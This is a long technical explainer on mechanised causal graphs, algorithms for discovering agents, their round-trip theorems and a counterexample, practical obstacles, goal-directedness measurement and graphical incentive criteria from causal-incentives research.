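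Algorithm 3 would give the wrong graph for such agents. It can also do so for an agent that plays plain best responses, even with a fixed order for breaking ties. If the worker breaks ties in favour of not studying, the rule for hard workers switches to "don't study" when s reaches zero. Algorithm 1 would detect this response and draw an edge that Algorithm 3 leaves out. Assumption 2 excludes this case by requiring best responses in every situation.

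Hammond and colleagues also explain how to derive a test for other kinds of agent. The first step is to list the probabilities that determine the agent's choice, and the second is to use d-separation to find the variables whose mechanisms could change any of them. The list for s-reachability contains only Pr(u | d, pa), while the list for plain best response also includes Pr(pa). An agent that always acts at random needs no probabilities, so its decision rule has no incoming mechanism edges.

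An agent that tries to minimise its utility in every situation needs the same probabilities as one that tries to maximise it. A worker who wanted the lowest payoff would therefore have the same incoming edges as a worker who wanted the highest.

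## When does a round trip return the same diagram, and what is lost?

Algorithm 3 turns a game graph into a mechanised causal graph, and Algorithm 2 does the reverse. If they are faithful translations, running one after the other should return the original. Kenton and colleagues state a theorem for each order, and the theorem for starting from a causal graph needs an extra condition.

### From a game to a causal graph and back

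Theorem 2 says that if a game graph satisfies the five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the same game graph.

For the job market game, Algorithm 3 draws five mechanism edges and marks two of them as terminal. Algorithm 2 uses only these two, and they are enough to recover the original game.

The general proof works the same way. Neither algorithm changes the object-level arrows. By Assumption 1, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, so every decision can reach one of its agent's utilities without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Algorithm 3 therefore gives every decision rule an incoming terminal edge and every utility's mechanism an outgoing one. It marks no edges between other kinds of variable as terminal. The connected groups determine the colours.

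The proof uses only Assumption 1. The other four assumptions are about how agents behave and what an experimenter can do, which neither algorithm takes into account. If the worker decided at random, the round trip would still return the same game graph, even though the causal graph in the middle would wrongly show the worker's rule responding to the firm's. A successful round trip shows that the two algorithms are consistent with each other, but not that either graph describes the real system.

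### From a causal graph to a game and back

Theorem 3 covers the other order. Applying Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3 returns the same mechanised causal graph if two conditions hold:

1. Algorithm 1 would produce the graph from some mechanised game that satisfies the five assumptions.
2. Every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge.

The job market example meets both conditions. Algorithm 2 discards all five mechanism edges, including the three ordinary ones it never used. Algorithm 3 can restore them because the s-reachability test determines from the game graph what each decision rule has to respond to.

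This direction is harder because a mechanised graph can hold more information than a game graph. A chain of three variables, like the mouse's D → X → U but with no labels yet, has six ordered pairs of mechanism variables. Each pair can have no edge, an ordinary edge or a terminal edge, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns. But only five game graphs on this chain satisfy Assumption 1. One has no agents, three have a single decision with a single utility somewhere after it, and one has two decisions followed by a utility. Any translation from the 729 patterns to these five graphs must therefore give some different patterns the same graph, so translating back can't recover them all.

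Many of those patterns could never arise in a real system, but some of the lost ones are ordinary. In the chain from rainfall to river level to flooding, suppose that decades of heavier rain deepen the river's channel, so the same storm raises the water less. The mechanism for river level then responds to the mechanism for rainfall, and Algorithm 1 draws an edge between them. The edge isn't terminal, because the channel would deepen even if flooding didn't depend on the river. Algorithm 2 therefore identifies no agents and removes the mechanisms. Algorithm 3 then has no decision rules to draw edges into, so the diagram it returns omits the effect of erosion.

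Suppose the field floods when the river rises by 1.8 metres. A big storm raises the river by 2 metres today but would raise it by only 1.5 metres in the deeper channel. For a wetter climate, someone working from the returned graph would predict floods that the deeper channel would prevent.

The second condition of Theorem 3 excludes such cases. By Assumption 4, only decisions have incoming terminal edges, so under this condition only decision rules can have parents. The condition holds automatically for chance and utility nodes as Hammond and colleagues define them, because the mechanisms of those nodes never have parents. It fails in one reading of a recommender system that Kenton and colleagues analyse, where the missing edge changes the conclusion about safety.

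Given that condition, the proof is short. Algorithm 2 returns the true game graph (Theorem 1), and Algorithm 3 finds the same edges in that graph as Algorithm 1 finds by experiment (Lemma 3). The proof depends on Lemma 3, which has an exception.

### A counterexample with chained utilities

The exception is the shop owner whose advertising affects next year's profit only through this year's profit. A smaller version of the game makes the calculation easier. The owner chooses a location A and then, knowing it, chooses whether to advertise (B = 1) or not (B = 0). This year's profit U1 depends on advertising, and next year's profit U2 depends on the location and this year's profit. The arrows are A → B, B → U1, U1 → U2 and A → U2.

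Like the larger version, this game satisfies Assumption 1, since A can reach both utilities and B can reach U1.

Now fix U1 = B and compare two mechanisms for next year's profit. Under one, U2 is always 0. Under the other, U2 = 2(1 − U1), perhaps because customers who buy this year have no need to buy again. The owner wants to maximize total profit.

| Owner's choice | Total if U2 = 0 | Total if U2 = 2(1 − U1) |
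|---|---|---|
| don't advertise (B = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| advertise (B = 1) | 1 | 1 |

The best choice changes from advertising to not advertising, so the advertising rule responds to U2's mechanism. As in the larger version, the edge passes both of Algorithm 1's tests and Algorithm 1 marks it as terminal, but Algorithm 3 draws it as an ordinary edge.

The measured causal graph meets both conditions of Theorem 3, but the round trip returns it with one label missing. A reader of the returned graph would conclude that the owner, when deciding on advertising, values next year's profit only as a means to something else.

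This is a counterexample to the theorem as Kenton and colleagues stated it in their August 2022 preprint. The gap comes from the part of Theorem 1's proof about colours, where they claim that every terminal edge matches a link in Assumption 1. They had shown only that every terminal edge runs from a utility to a decision. Theorem 1 itself still holds, since the extra edge joins two variables that already share a colour. Theorem 2 also holds, because Algorithm 3 still marks enough edges to connect the group.

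The size of the payoffs also matters. If U1 can be 0 or 1 but U2 can only be 0 or 0.5, the effect of advertising on next year's profit is too small to outweigh its effect on this year's. No change in U2's mechanism can then alter the best B, so Algorithm 1 finds no edge. Algorithm 3 still draws an ordinary edge because U2 is s-reachable.

The problem disappears if utilities can't have children, because no path can then run through one utility to another. That rule would also exclude Kenton and colleagues' diagram of actor-critic learning, in which the actor's utility is a parent of the critic's. It is enough to require that no utility be a descendant of another utility of the same agent. The shop owner's game meets this requirement if it is redrawn with this year's profit as a chance node and a separate, childless utility node that copies it.

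### What neither graph records

Both theorems are about graphs, and a graph leaves out much of the model it came from.

| Information | Mechanised causal graph | Game graph |
|---|---|---|
| arrows between object-level variables | yes | yes |
| what each decision rule responds to | yes | not drawn, but s-reachability recovers it under the assumptions |
| what other mechanisms respond to | yes | no |
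| which agent owns each decision and utility | only as far as terminal edges connect them | yes |
| probabilities and payoffs | no | no |
| which decision rules or equilibrium the agents settle on | no | no |

The mouse's graphs are the same whether the cheese is usually on the left or the right, so a reader can't tell from either one which way the mouse will run. A modeller can keep the probabilities and payoffs by carrying them over separately, since both kinds of model use them in the same form.

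Decision rules are more of a problem because a game diagram deliberately leaves them blank. Converting a complete structural causal model (SCM) into a game and then solving the game gives the best decision rule, which may not be the one the agent was using. For example, the stubborn mouse goes left only when the chance of cheese on the right is below 0.2. If that chance is 0.3, the mouse still goes right and eats 40% of the time, whereas in the solved game it goes left and eats 60% of the time.

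Even with perfectly rational agents, the round trip may not return the original rules. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and we start from an SCM in which everybody studies. If we turn this model into a game and solve it, we get all three kinds of Nash equilibrium, and nothing in the game shows which one we started from.

Even with a fixed order for breaking ties, the job market model can have more than one solution. Suppose the firm rejects any kind of applicant that it never meets. If nobody studies, it hires people without degrees and would reject a graduate, so nobody has a reason to study. If everybody studies, it hires graduates and would reject anyone else, so everybody has a reason to study. Both situations are equilibria, which violates Kenton and colleagues' assumption that the model has a unique solution. The rationality relations of Hammond and colleagues allow both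 solutions, but don't show which one the original model had.

### Different games with the same causal graph

When a game violates Assumption 1, translating it to a causal graph and back can return a different game. In each case, this happens because Algorithm 3 gives two different games the same mechanised graph, and Algorithm 2 can return only one of them.

This also limits what a modeller can learn from checking a translation. In the three cases below, the opposite round trip, from causal graph to game graph and back, returns the causal graph unchanged even though the game graph is wrong.

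#### Two agents with one utility

In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences only the human knows. Kenton and colleagues consider a version in which the human and the robot each make two decisions, all of which affect a shared utility. They believe Algorithm 1 gives the right causal graph here. But the terminal edges all start from the same utility, so Algorithm 2 gives all four decisions the same colour and merges the human and the robot into one agent.

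A smaller example shows how this affects predictions. A human wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and gestures left or right. The robot sees the gesture but not which drink the human wants, then brings a drink. Both get a payoff of 1 if it is the drink the human wants and 0 otherwise.

A single agent choosing both decision rules would pick a code, such as left for tea and right for coffee, and always get 1. Two agents might do the same, but the human might instead gesture at random while the robot always brings tea. Neither can then do better by changing only its own rule, because the robot ignores the gestures and the gestures carry no information. They get 0.5 on average. The merged diagram rules out this failure to coordinate.

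Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help separate such agents. A game has sufficient recall if no agent has decision rules that depend on each other in a circle. In the drinks example, the robot's best rule depends on what the human's gestures mean, and the human's best rule depends on how the robot reads them. If the game has sufficient recall, these two rules must belong to different agents.

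The condition shows that there must be more than one agent, but not how to divide the decisions among them. Treating every decision as a separate agent always removes the circles, so in the full assistance game one would still need a reason to keep the human's two decisions together. It can also split a single agent in two. For example, someone who leaves a note for tomorrow, and by then remembers only what it says, has the same graph as the human and the robot. Telling these two cases apart requires knowledge from outside the graph.

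If the robot could see what the human wanted, the circle would disappear. The merger would remain but do little harm, since the robot would bring the right drink whatever the human did.

#### One agent with two tasks

Suppose the mouse also chooses between two nests every evening, and its warmth depends only on the nest. Direction and cheese form one group, and nest and warmth form another. Algorithm 3 draws a terminal edge within each group, and Algorithm 2 then represents the one mouse as two agents.

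As long as the tasks stay separate, the mistake doesn't affect any prediction about behaviour. The mouse maximises the sum of cheese and warmth, and since each choice affects only one part of the sum, it can make each choice as though the other didn't exist, exactly as two mice would.

The difference matters once somebody connects the tasks. Suppose the right-hand square is now wet, and a mouse that ends up there makes the nest damp, which lowers the utility of whoever sleeps in it by 1. Going right instead of left raises the chance of ending up on the right by 0.5, so it lowers the sleeper's expected utility by 0.5, while the mouse that moves gains only 0.40 from cheese. If the same mouse does both, it will now go left, but if another mouse sleeps in the nest, the first will keep going right.

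This experiment could distinguish one mouse from two, but Algorithm 1 doesn't include it. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter change how a variable depends on its existing parents, but not add new parents. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume, for simplicity, that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently.

#### An agent that can't reach its own utility

In Kenton and colleagues' other example, one agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. Suppose, for instance, that a bus company sends its bus to either the market or the station. A stallholder must set up before the bus arrives, and earns 1 if the stall is where the bus goes and 0 otherwise. The company collects the same fares wherever the bus goes, but it owns the pitch at the station and receives a rent of 1 if the stall is there.

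The company's decision rule is the timetable, and its decision is where the bus goes on a given day. The stallholder knows the timetable but not whether today's bus will follow it, so she moves the stall if the company changes the timetable but not if it sends one bus somewhere else.

Algorithm 1 finds that the stallholder's rule responds to the timetable and to the stallholder's own payoffs, and that the edge from the payoffs is terminal. It finds nothing that the timetable responds to, because the bus's destination has no effect on the rent when the stallholder's rule is fixed. The company is therefore indifferent and chooses the timetable by its tie-breaking order. Algorithm 2 then returns a game in which the stallholder is the only agent, and the bus and the rent are chance nodes.

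If each agent could affect only the other's utility, neither would have a reason to respond to anything, and the algorithm would find no agents.

### Agents that use the influence of their decision rule

A shrewd bus company would not treat the two timetables as equivalent. The stall goes to whichever place the timetable lists, and the company collects 1 if that is the station and nothing if it is the market. The company's decision rule can influence its utility even though its decision can't, because the stallholder responds to the rule.

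Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude this kind of strategy. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use it and how to generalise Algorithm 2 to handle those agents.

Changing Algorithm 2 would not be enough, because Algorithm 1 holds every other mechanism fixed, including the stallholder's rule, when it tests whether the timetable responds to the rent. A shrewd company that knows this cannot influence the stall, so it becomes indifferent too, and the test removes the response it would need to detect.

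The obvious fix is to let the stallholder adapt during the test. The company then changes the timetable if its rent comes from the market pitch instead of the station. If the stallholder's earnings stop depending on the bus, the stallholder ignores the timetable and the company stops responding to the rent. The edge from the rent's mechanism to the timetable would pass both tests, and Algorithm 2 would correctly label the bus a decision and the rent a utility.

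But Algorithm 1 holds the other rules fixed so that indirect responses aren't counted as direct ones. Letting other agents adapt would bring back that confusion and the problem of several equilibria. A repaired procedure would have to distinguish a response that passes through another agent's rule from one that exploits it.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, provide a precise way to describe the shrewd company. They use mechanised graphs to compare decision theories, which are accounts of how an agent should calculate the expected utility of its options. Writing D for a decision and D̃ for its decision rule, three of their formulas are:

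- E[U | do(D = d), observations] for causal decision theory, which considers only what the action itself brings about
- E[U | D = d, observations] for evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action reveals about the rest of the world
- E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)] for updateless causal decision theory, which chooses a whole rule and doesn't condition on what the agent has observed

A company that follows causal decision theory is indifferent about where to send the bus, because neither destination affects the rent. If it follows updateless causal decision theory, it compares timetables and chooses the station. A company that follows evidential decision theory also sends the bus to the station, provided that it is initially unsure which timetable it follows. A bus at the station is then evidence that the timetable sends it there, and therefore that there is a stall at the station.

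The bus company's situation resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. You can see inside two boxes, one of which contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the other if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both gets you $1,000 more than leaving the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential agents therefore take both, and MacDermott and colleagues put their expected winnings at about $11,000. An agent that chooses the best rule in advance and keeps to it leaves the $1,000 whenever it sees the million, and expects $990,010. The predictor corresponds to the stallholder because it responds to the agent's rule, not to the action the agent later takes.

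Some agents' rules are connected in a way that neither kind of graph can record. Suppose Alice and Bob, the two prisoners, are copies of the same program. If each treats the other's rule as fixed, both defect and serve two years each. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent instead asks what would happen if its decision function gave a different output everywhere it runs. Alice and Bob would then both cooperate and serve one year each. But a game graph has no label for "same program", and Algorithm 3 draws the same edges between the rules of two copies as between the rules of two strangers.

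An experiment could also tell us more about an updateless causal agent than about a functional one. For the updateless causal agent, MacDermott and colleagues propose randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents and recording what happens, which is close to what Algorithm 1 already does. For a functional agent, the experimenter would need to know what would change if every instance of a program had produced a different policy. MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say how to find this out, even in principle.

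They consider only problems with a single decision variable, and they suggest using their framework to study the incentives of such agents but don't do so themselves. Their formulas describe what the shrewd bus company is doing, but identifying it as an agent would take a new version of Algorithm 2, which they don't provide.

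## What does it take to translate a real system?

In the mouse example, somebody has already chosen the variables, decided what counts as one round and given the mouse time to learn. Anyone running Algorithm 1 on a real system has to make these choices first, and the choices can change which agents the algorithm finds, or whether it finds any.

### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much the labels depend on the variables. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a factory builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect (C), so the graph is B → T → C. If customers switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, different readings count as correct, and a designer who knows about the switch draws a different blueprint. The designer would also draw a different one if the factory started reading blueprints by another convention.

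Three modellers who include different variables get three different sets of labels:

| Variables included | Blueprint (B) | Thermometer (T) | Correct reading (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | decision | chance | utility |
| T and C | left out | decision | utility |
| B and T | decision | utility | left out |

The first two modellers mean different things by "T's mechanism", which is why they seem to disagree about whether it responds to the switch. With B in the model, T's mechanism is how the factory turns a blueprint into an instrument, and the switch to Celsius doesn't affect that. Without B, it is the overall mix of thermometers the factory produces, which changes when the designer changes the blueprint.

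Kenton and colleagues don't regard this as a fault. A designer did decide to produce a certain kind of thermometer, and it is natural enough to say that they chose a blueprint in order to get one. Causal graphs depend on which variables are included in the same way, since an arrow between two variables counts as direct only until somebody adds another variable between them.

But people usually want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict what it will do when something changes, including things they left out of the model. The third modeller, who labels the thermometer a utility, would expect the designer to keep making Fahrenheit thermometers after the switch. The labels are reliable for questions about the variables in the model but can mislead about anything further downstream. A modeller can reduce this risk by adding a possible further consequence and repeating the tests for a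 terminal edge. If the utility label moves downstream, the earlier "goal" was only a means. Even if the label doesn't move, there may still be a later consequence that nobody has thought to add.

A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* helps explain why means and ends are so hard to tell apart. The paper gives a decision a score based on how well a goal predicts it. If some set of variables blocks every path between a decision and its target, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The mouse's position blocks the only path from its choice to the cheese, so its choice scores at least as high for position as for eating the cheese. The theorem also means that an observer can find evidence of goals without looking far ahead, because an agent with a goal for next week will also appear to have one for tomorrow.

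Replying to a comment on the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted online, Kenton wrote that he expects merging variables into coarser ones to preserve the presence or absence of agency, though not the number of agents or the labels. He had no results on this. Leaving variables out can hide an agent. For example, a model containing only the blueprint and the amount of ink it uses would show no agent, because the designer doesn't care about ink.

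Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set every variable, including every mechanism, and that one variable's value should never rule out a value of another. For example, a model can't contain variables for the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

Kenton and colleagues also warn against drawing a decision rule, or policy, as if it were an ordinary variable. Langlois and Everitt had earlier diagrammed a system whose actions a human can override, with an arrow from the override to the system's policy. A reader could take this arrow to mean that the system sees, before it acts, whether a human has overridden it. Kenton and colleagues redraw it as a mechanism edge, which means only that the policy depends on how likely an override is.

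Even node labels that seem obvious depend on the question being asked. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* treats a state's military strength as a chance node in its model of deterrence, but notes that this may be wrong if the state can choose to build up its forces.

### Choosing what counts as a round

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Ryan Carey asked in a comment whether a spinal reflex would then count as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that both inherit their agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted them with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts half-developed.

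Everitt also directed Carey to an appendix that derives the mechanism variables from a repeated game. The example is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms and learns from the rewards. The construction goes as follows:

1. Draw two rounds. In each round, the chosen arm affects the reward. The player's rule for choosing is the arm's mechanism, and the machine's payout odds are the reward's mechanism.
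2. Add the player's learning, as arrows from the first round's arm and reward to the second round's rule.
3. Remove the first round's arm and reward by averaging over them. The first round's payout odds used to affect the second round's rule through the reward, and now have a direct arrow to it.
4. Merge the two rules into one variable, and the two sets of payout odds into another. To measure the merged rule, look at the second round. To set it, set both rounds.

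The resulting mechanised graph has an edge from the payout odds to the rule. This edge is terminal, like the one from the cheese to the mouse's rule, so Algorithm 2 labels the arm a decision and the reward a utility.

Step 3 is complicated by the fact that the first round's rule also affects the second round's, because the arms the player tries determine what it learns. Merging the two rules would create a loop from the rule to itself, which Kenton and colleagues never allow, so the modeller has to drop the arrow from the first rule to the second. This is harmless if the player keeps trying both arms. But a player that always pulls the left arm will never find out that the right one has started paying more, and an experimenter would conclude that the player doesn't respond to the right arm's odds.

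The bandit construction answers part of Carey's objection by showing where the mechanism variables come from. Someone still has to decide what counts as a round, and that choice can determine whether a program with fixed code is an agent.

Suppose such a program steers a robot mouse through the three icy squares a hundred times. It picks its first direction at random, then repeats its choice after finding cheese and switches after missing. With the usual ice and cheese, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%, and the program soon picks right in 70% of rounds. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the program picks right in 30% of rounds. If the robot's position no longer depends on the program's choice, the program picks right half the time wherever the cheese is.

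The robot's response to the cheese therefore passes both tests for a terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 labels the robot's direction in a late round as a decision. The robot isn't playing a best response, which would be to go right every time, but the weaker conditions for finding a decision don't require one.

If we treat all hundred moves as a single round, the results of earlier moves become things the robot observes. Its rule is "repeat after success, switch after failure". That rule is the same wherever the cheese is, so the procedure finds no agent.

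A language model whose weights stay fixed raises the same question when it adapts within a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that two buttons have swapped functions, and the model presses the other one. If one round is a whole conversation, the message is an observation, and the model's rule for turning messages into actions hasn't changed. If one round is a single press, the swap is a change of mechanism, and the model has learned about it and changed its rule for pressing in response. Kenton and colleagues' view that a trained policy generally isn't an agent fits the first description. The second seems more useful for predicting what the model will do later in the same conversation.

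A system that adapts without outside help may still not be a proper agent in Everitt's sense. The robot mouse needs no redesign when the cheese moves, but it seeks cheese only because a programmer wrote "repeat after success". If the programmer had swapped the two halves of the rule, the mouse would avoid cheese just as flexibly.

### Letting the agent know

Kenton and colleagues mention two ways besides repeated trials for an agent to learn about a changed mechanism: telling people in ordinary language, and retraining a machine-learning system in the changed environment.

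These methods test different things. Telling a firm that its customers have become more price-sensitive is quick, but the firm may not believe it, and then the experimenter learns more about the firm's trust than about its goals. Retraining tests the training process rather than the finished system. Repeated trials test whatever learns between rounds, if it keeps exploring and the experimenter waits long enough. An experimenter who reports finding an agent should also report how the agent found out about the change.

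### The number of experiments

Assumption 5 requires that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. A binary variable with k binary parents has 2^k possible combinations of inputs and two possible outputs for each, so it has 2^(2^k) possible deterministic mechanisms: 4 for one parent, 16 for two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four.

Kenton estimated in another comment that the running time of causal discovery grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow at about that rate. The mouse model has six variables including mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs, and the job market has ten, which makes 90. But each pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables.

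In the mouse example, the ice and the cheese have four deterministic mechanisms each, so there are 16 combinations, and the mouse has to learn afresh in every one. The job market example needs many more experiments. Suppose we want to confirm that the worker's rule doesn't respond directly to the firm's payoffs, and simplify by letting each utility take only two values. The mechanism for temperament has 2 settings, the firm's hiring rule has 4 and the worker's payoffs have 256, which gives 2,048 combinations. In each one we have to try 16 versions of the firm's payoffs, or 32,768 experiments in total.

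Finding an edge can take far less work than ruling one out, because a single difference is enough to show that the edge exists. Somebody who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can melt the ice, move the cheese to the other side and see whether the mouse follows. Showing that the edge is terminal takes more work, because the second test requires the response to disappear under every setting that makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse example has eight such combinations of deterministic mechanisms.

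The theorems leave out sampling error, since Algorithm 1 takes exact probability distributions as input. Suppose we estimate the worker's rule from samples and run one statistical test per background, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 2,048 backgrounds we should expect about 100 false alarms, and Algorithm 1 draws an edge after just one. Any practical version would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore more data.

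Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that testing each pair of variables separately may not be the most efficient method. Faster discovery algorithms exist for graphs with and without cycles, but they usually need stronger assumptions. Merging variables also reduces the number of experiments. For example, a coarser model treats the actor and critic as one agent.

### Working from observational data

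Often nobody can run such experiments, and the only data are records of what happened. Kenton and colleagues leave open when such observational data would be enough to discover agents. They mention work by Correa and Bareinboim on calculating the effects of soft interventions from observational data, which might be a starting point.

Records are hard to interpret even when they cover the mechanisms. Suppose that in weeks when the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse usually goes right. The mouse may be following the cheese, or its keeper may be putting the cheese where the mouse tends to go. In the second case the keeper would be the agent, and the mouse might not be one.

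Agents also tend to break the assumptions that causal discovery relies on. One is faithfulness, the assumption that two variables are independent in the data only if the causal structure makes them so. A good thermostat violates this assumption by keeping a room at 20 degrees however cold it is outside, so the records show no relation between outdoor and indoor temperature, although cold weather does cool the room. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* notes that the usual algorithms also assume independent observations, whereas an agent that learns from one round to the next makes later rounds depend on earlier ones.

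More modest questions may be answerable, such as which agents are most inclined to game a decision rule. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) presents a method for answering this question and applies it to upcoding in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Upcoding means recording a patient's condition as more serious than it is in order to collect a higher payment. The data only partly determine how strongly each agent games the system, but they are enough to rank the agents.

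This works because the method already assumes that the agents maximise utility and that gaming, rather than factors such as quality of care, explains every difference in their behaviour. The paper describes key assumptions as strong and impossible to verify with a statistical test. So the method measures how agents behave once somebody has identified them, but doesn't discover them.

### Software and applied models

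The main software for influence diagrams of this kind is *PyCID*, a Python library from the Causal Incentives project. It can compute optimal policies and Nash equilibria, work out the effects of interventions and check graphical criteria for incentives. The user has to state which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the library's feature list doesn't include a way to discover them. The code was last changed in September 2023, according to a 2025 record on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

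Algorithms 2 and 3 would be fairly easy to add, since they only manipulate graphs. Algorithm 1 needs a system to experiment on.

Applied work on causal games is also at an early stage. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* reports that practical applications of such models remain limited, and its own deterrence model is an illustration with invented payoffs. Building a causal game requires the graph, the payoffs and the probabilities for the chance nodes, which can be obtained, for instance, by questioning experts. The modeller doesn't have to specify the agents' decision rules, because these come from solving the game. But the deterrence game has eight Nash equilibria, and the review computes the effect of its intervention in only one.

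The review leaves out pre-policy interventions on the grounds that they have no further implications for practical implementation. That is hard to accept, because in the job market example the result of sending everyone to university depended on whether the firm knew about it. An applied modeller therefore also has to ask the experts who would know about an intervention.

### Measuring goal-directedness

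The graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a possible decision and a possible utility, MEG measures how much better the utility predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

To make predictions, it needs a model of an agent that pursues the utility with some level of skill. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, it takes the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies choose an action d with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d), where β is zero for random behaviour and grows as the agent gets more reliable. The score uses whichever β fits best:

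MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | observations) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

The mouse in the paper's example sees which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one binary choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect.

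MacDermott and his co-authors tested the measure on a laptop, in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. In the first experiment, they made policies act at random in a growing share of steps. The score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 at 10% random steps to 0.2 at 50%, and was close to zero at higher shares.

The second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The scores mostly fell, from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9, as the task got easier and success became weaker evidence of trying. When a neural network instead searched for the utility that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, which made them look like good policies for a narrower goal. The search isn't guaranteed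 to find the best explanation, and for the one-square goal it reached 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward.

The score depends heavily on which variables the model includes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure whether a language model is directed towards the text it writes. And if the variables leave out the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low.

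The measure also depends only on what a system does in its present environment. When the cheese is usually on the right, the clockwork toy that can only roll right gets the full 0.69 for cheese, just as the mouse does. Algorithm 1 distinguishes them by moving the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that computing the score under interventions might fix this. The standard score wouldn't be enough here, because it is the same for the worst possible policy as for the best, so the toy would still get 0.69 after the cheese moved to the left. The paper mentions a variant that makes the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. With that variant, the toy's score would change from 0.69 to −0.69, while a mouse that adapted would stay at 0.69.

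### Has anyone run the discovery algorithms?

No published work appears to have run Algorithm 1 on data from a real system or a simulation. Kenton and colleagues work out the graphs in their examples by reasoning about what the experiments would show, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the procedure as theoretical.

In reply to a question about how much computation is needed, Everitt wrote that the work's main value is in clarifying concepts, and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. That is a fair defence of the definition of an agent, but a weaker defence of the claim that the procedure gives modellers extra assurance about their diagrams, because a thought experiment relies on the modeller's own beliefs about how the system would respond.

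Kenton and colleagues suggest automating the procedure in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. The robot mouse would make a small first test, since there are 16 combinations of deterministic ice and cheese settings to try and the correct answer is already known.

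## Why does the translation matter for analysing incentives?

Everitt and colleagues showed that, for one agent making one decision, the arrows of a game diagram are sometimes enough to determine what a trained system has an incentive to influence. If a diagram lacks a certain kind of path, the agent has no incentive of the corresponding kind, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. A designer can therefore rule out some bad behaviour before training, but only if the diagram is right. Kenton and colleagues analyse several systems for which a reasonable-looking diagram is misleading.

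### Four questions about one decision

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have in a diagram with a single decision D, and prove a graphical criterion for each.

| Property | Question | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| value of information | Would the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | after adding an arrow X → D, an open path from X to a utility downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations |
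| response incentive | Under every optimal policy, can changing X change the decision? | a directed path from X to D, after deleting useless information edges |
| value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also choose how X depends on its parents? | a directed path from X to a utility, after the same deletion |
| instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | a directed path from D through X to a utility |

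An information edge is useless if the observation it provides fails the test for value of information. The test applies only to variables that the decision can't affect, because adding an information edge from any other variable to the decision would create a loop.

All four properties show up in the mouse example if we give the cheese's location its own node C, with an arrow to U. The mouse goes right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If it could see where the cheese was before choosing, it would go there and eat whenever it didn't slip, which is 75% of the time. The cheese's location therefore has a value of information of 0.05.

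If the mouse could control how its position depends on its choice, it would eliminate the slipping and eat 90% of the time, so control over position is worth 0.20. Control over the cheese's location is worth 0.05, because the mouse would always put the cheese on the right but could still slip.

In the example, the mouse observes nothing, so it has no response incentive. If it could smell where the cheese was, there would be a path from C through the smell to D, and every optimal policy would send the mouse left when somebody moved the cheese to the left. Hearing a bell that rings at random would not create a response incentive, because the arrow from the bell to D is useless and the criterion deletes it.

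For the instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues use a counterfactual within a counterfactual. The agent keeps its optimal decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has the incentive:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Suppose the mouse goes right but ends up wherever going left would have put it. Utility depends only on position and cheese, so the mouse's expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The mouse therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its position, as the path D → X → U suggests.

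The agent has no such incentive on the cheese's location, which it would like to control but can't, or on the temperature of the right-hand square, which it raises slightly but doesn't care about. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a fifth property, the impact incentive, which covers influence whether it serves the agent's utility or is only a side effect.

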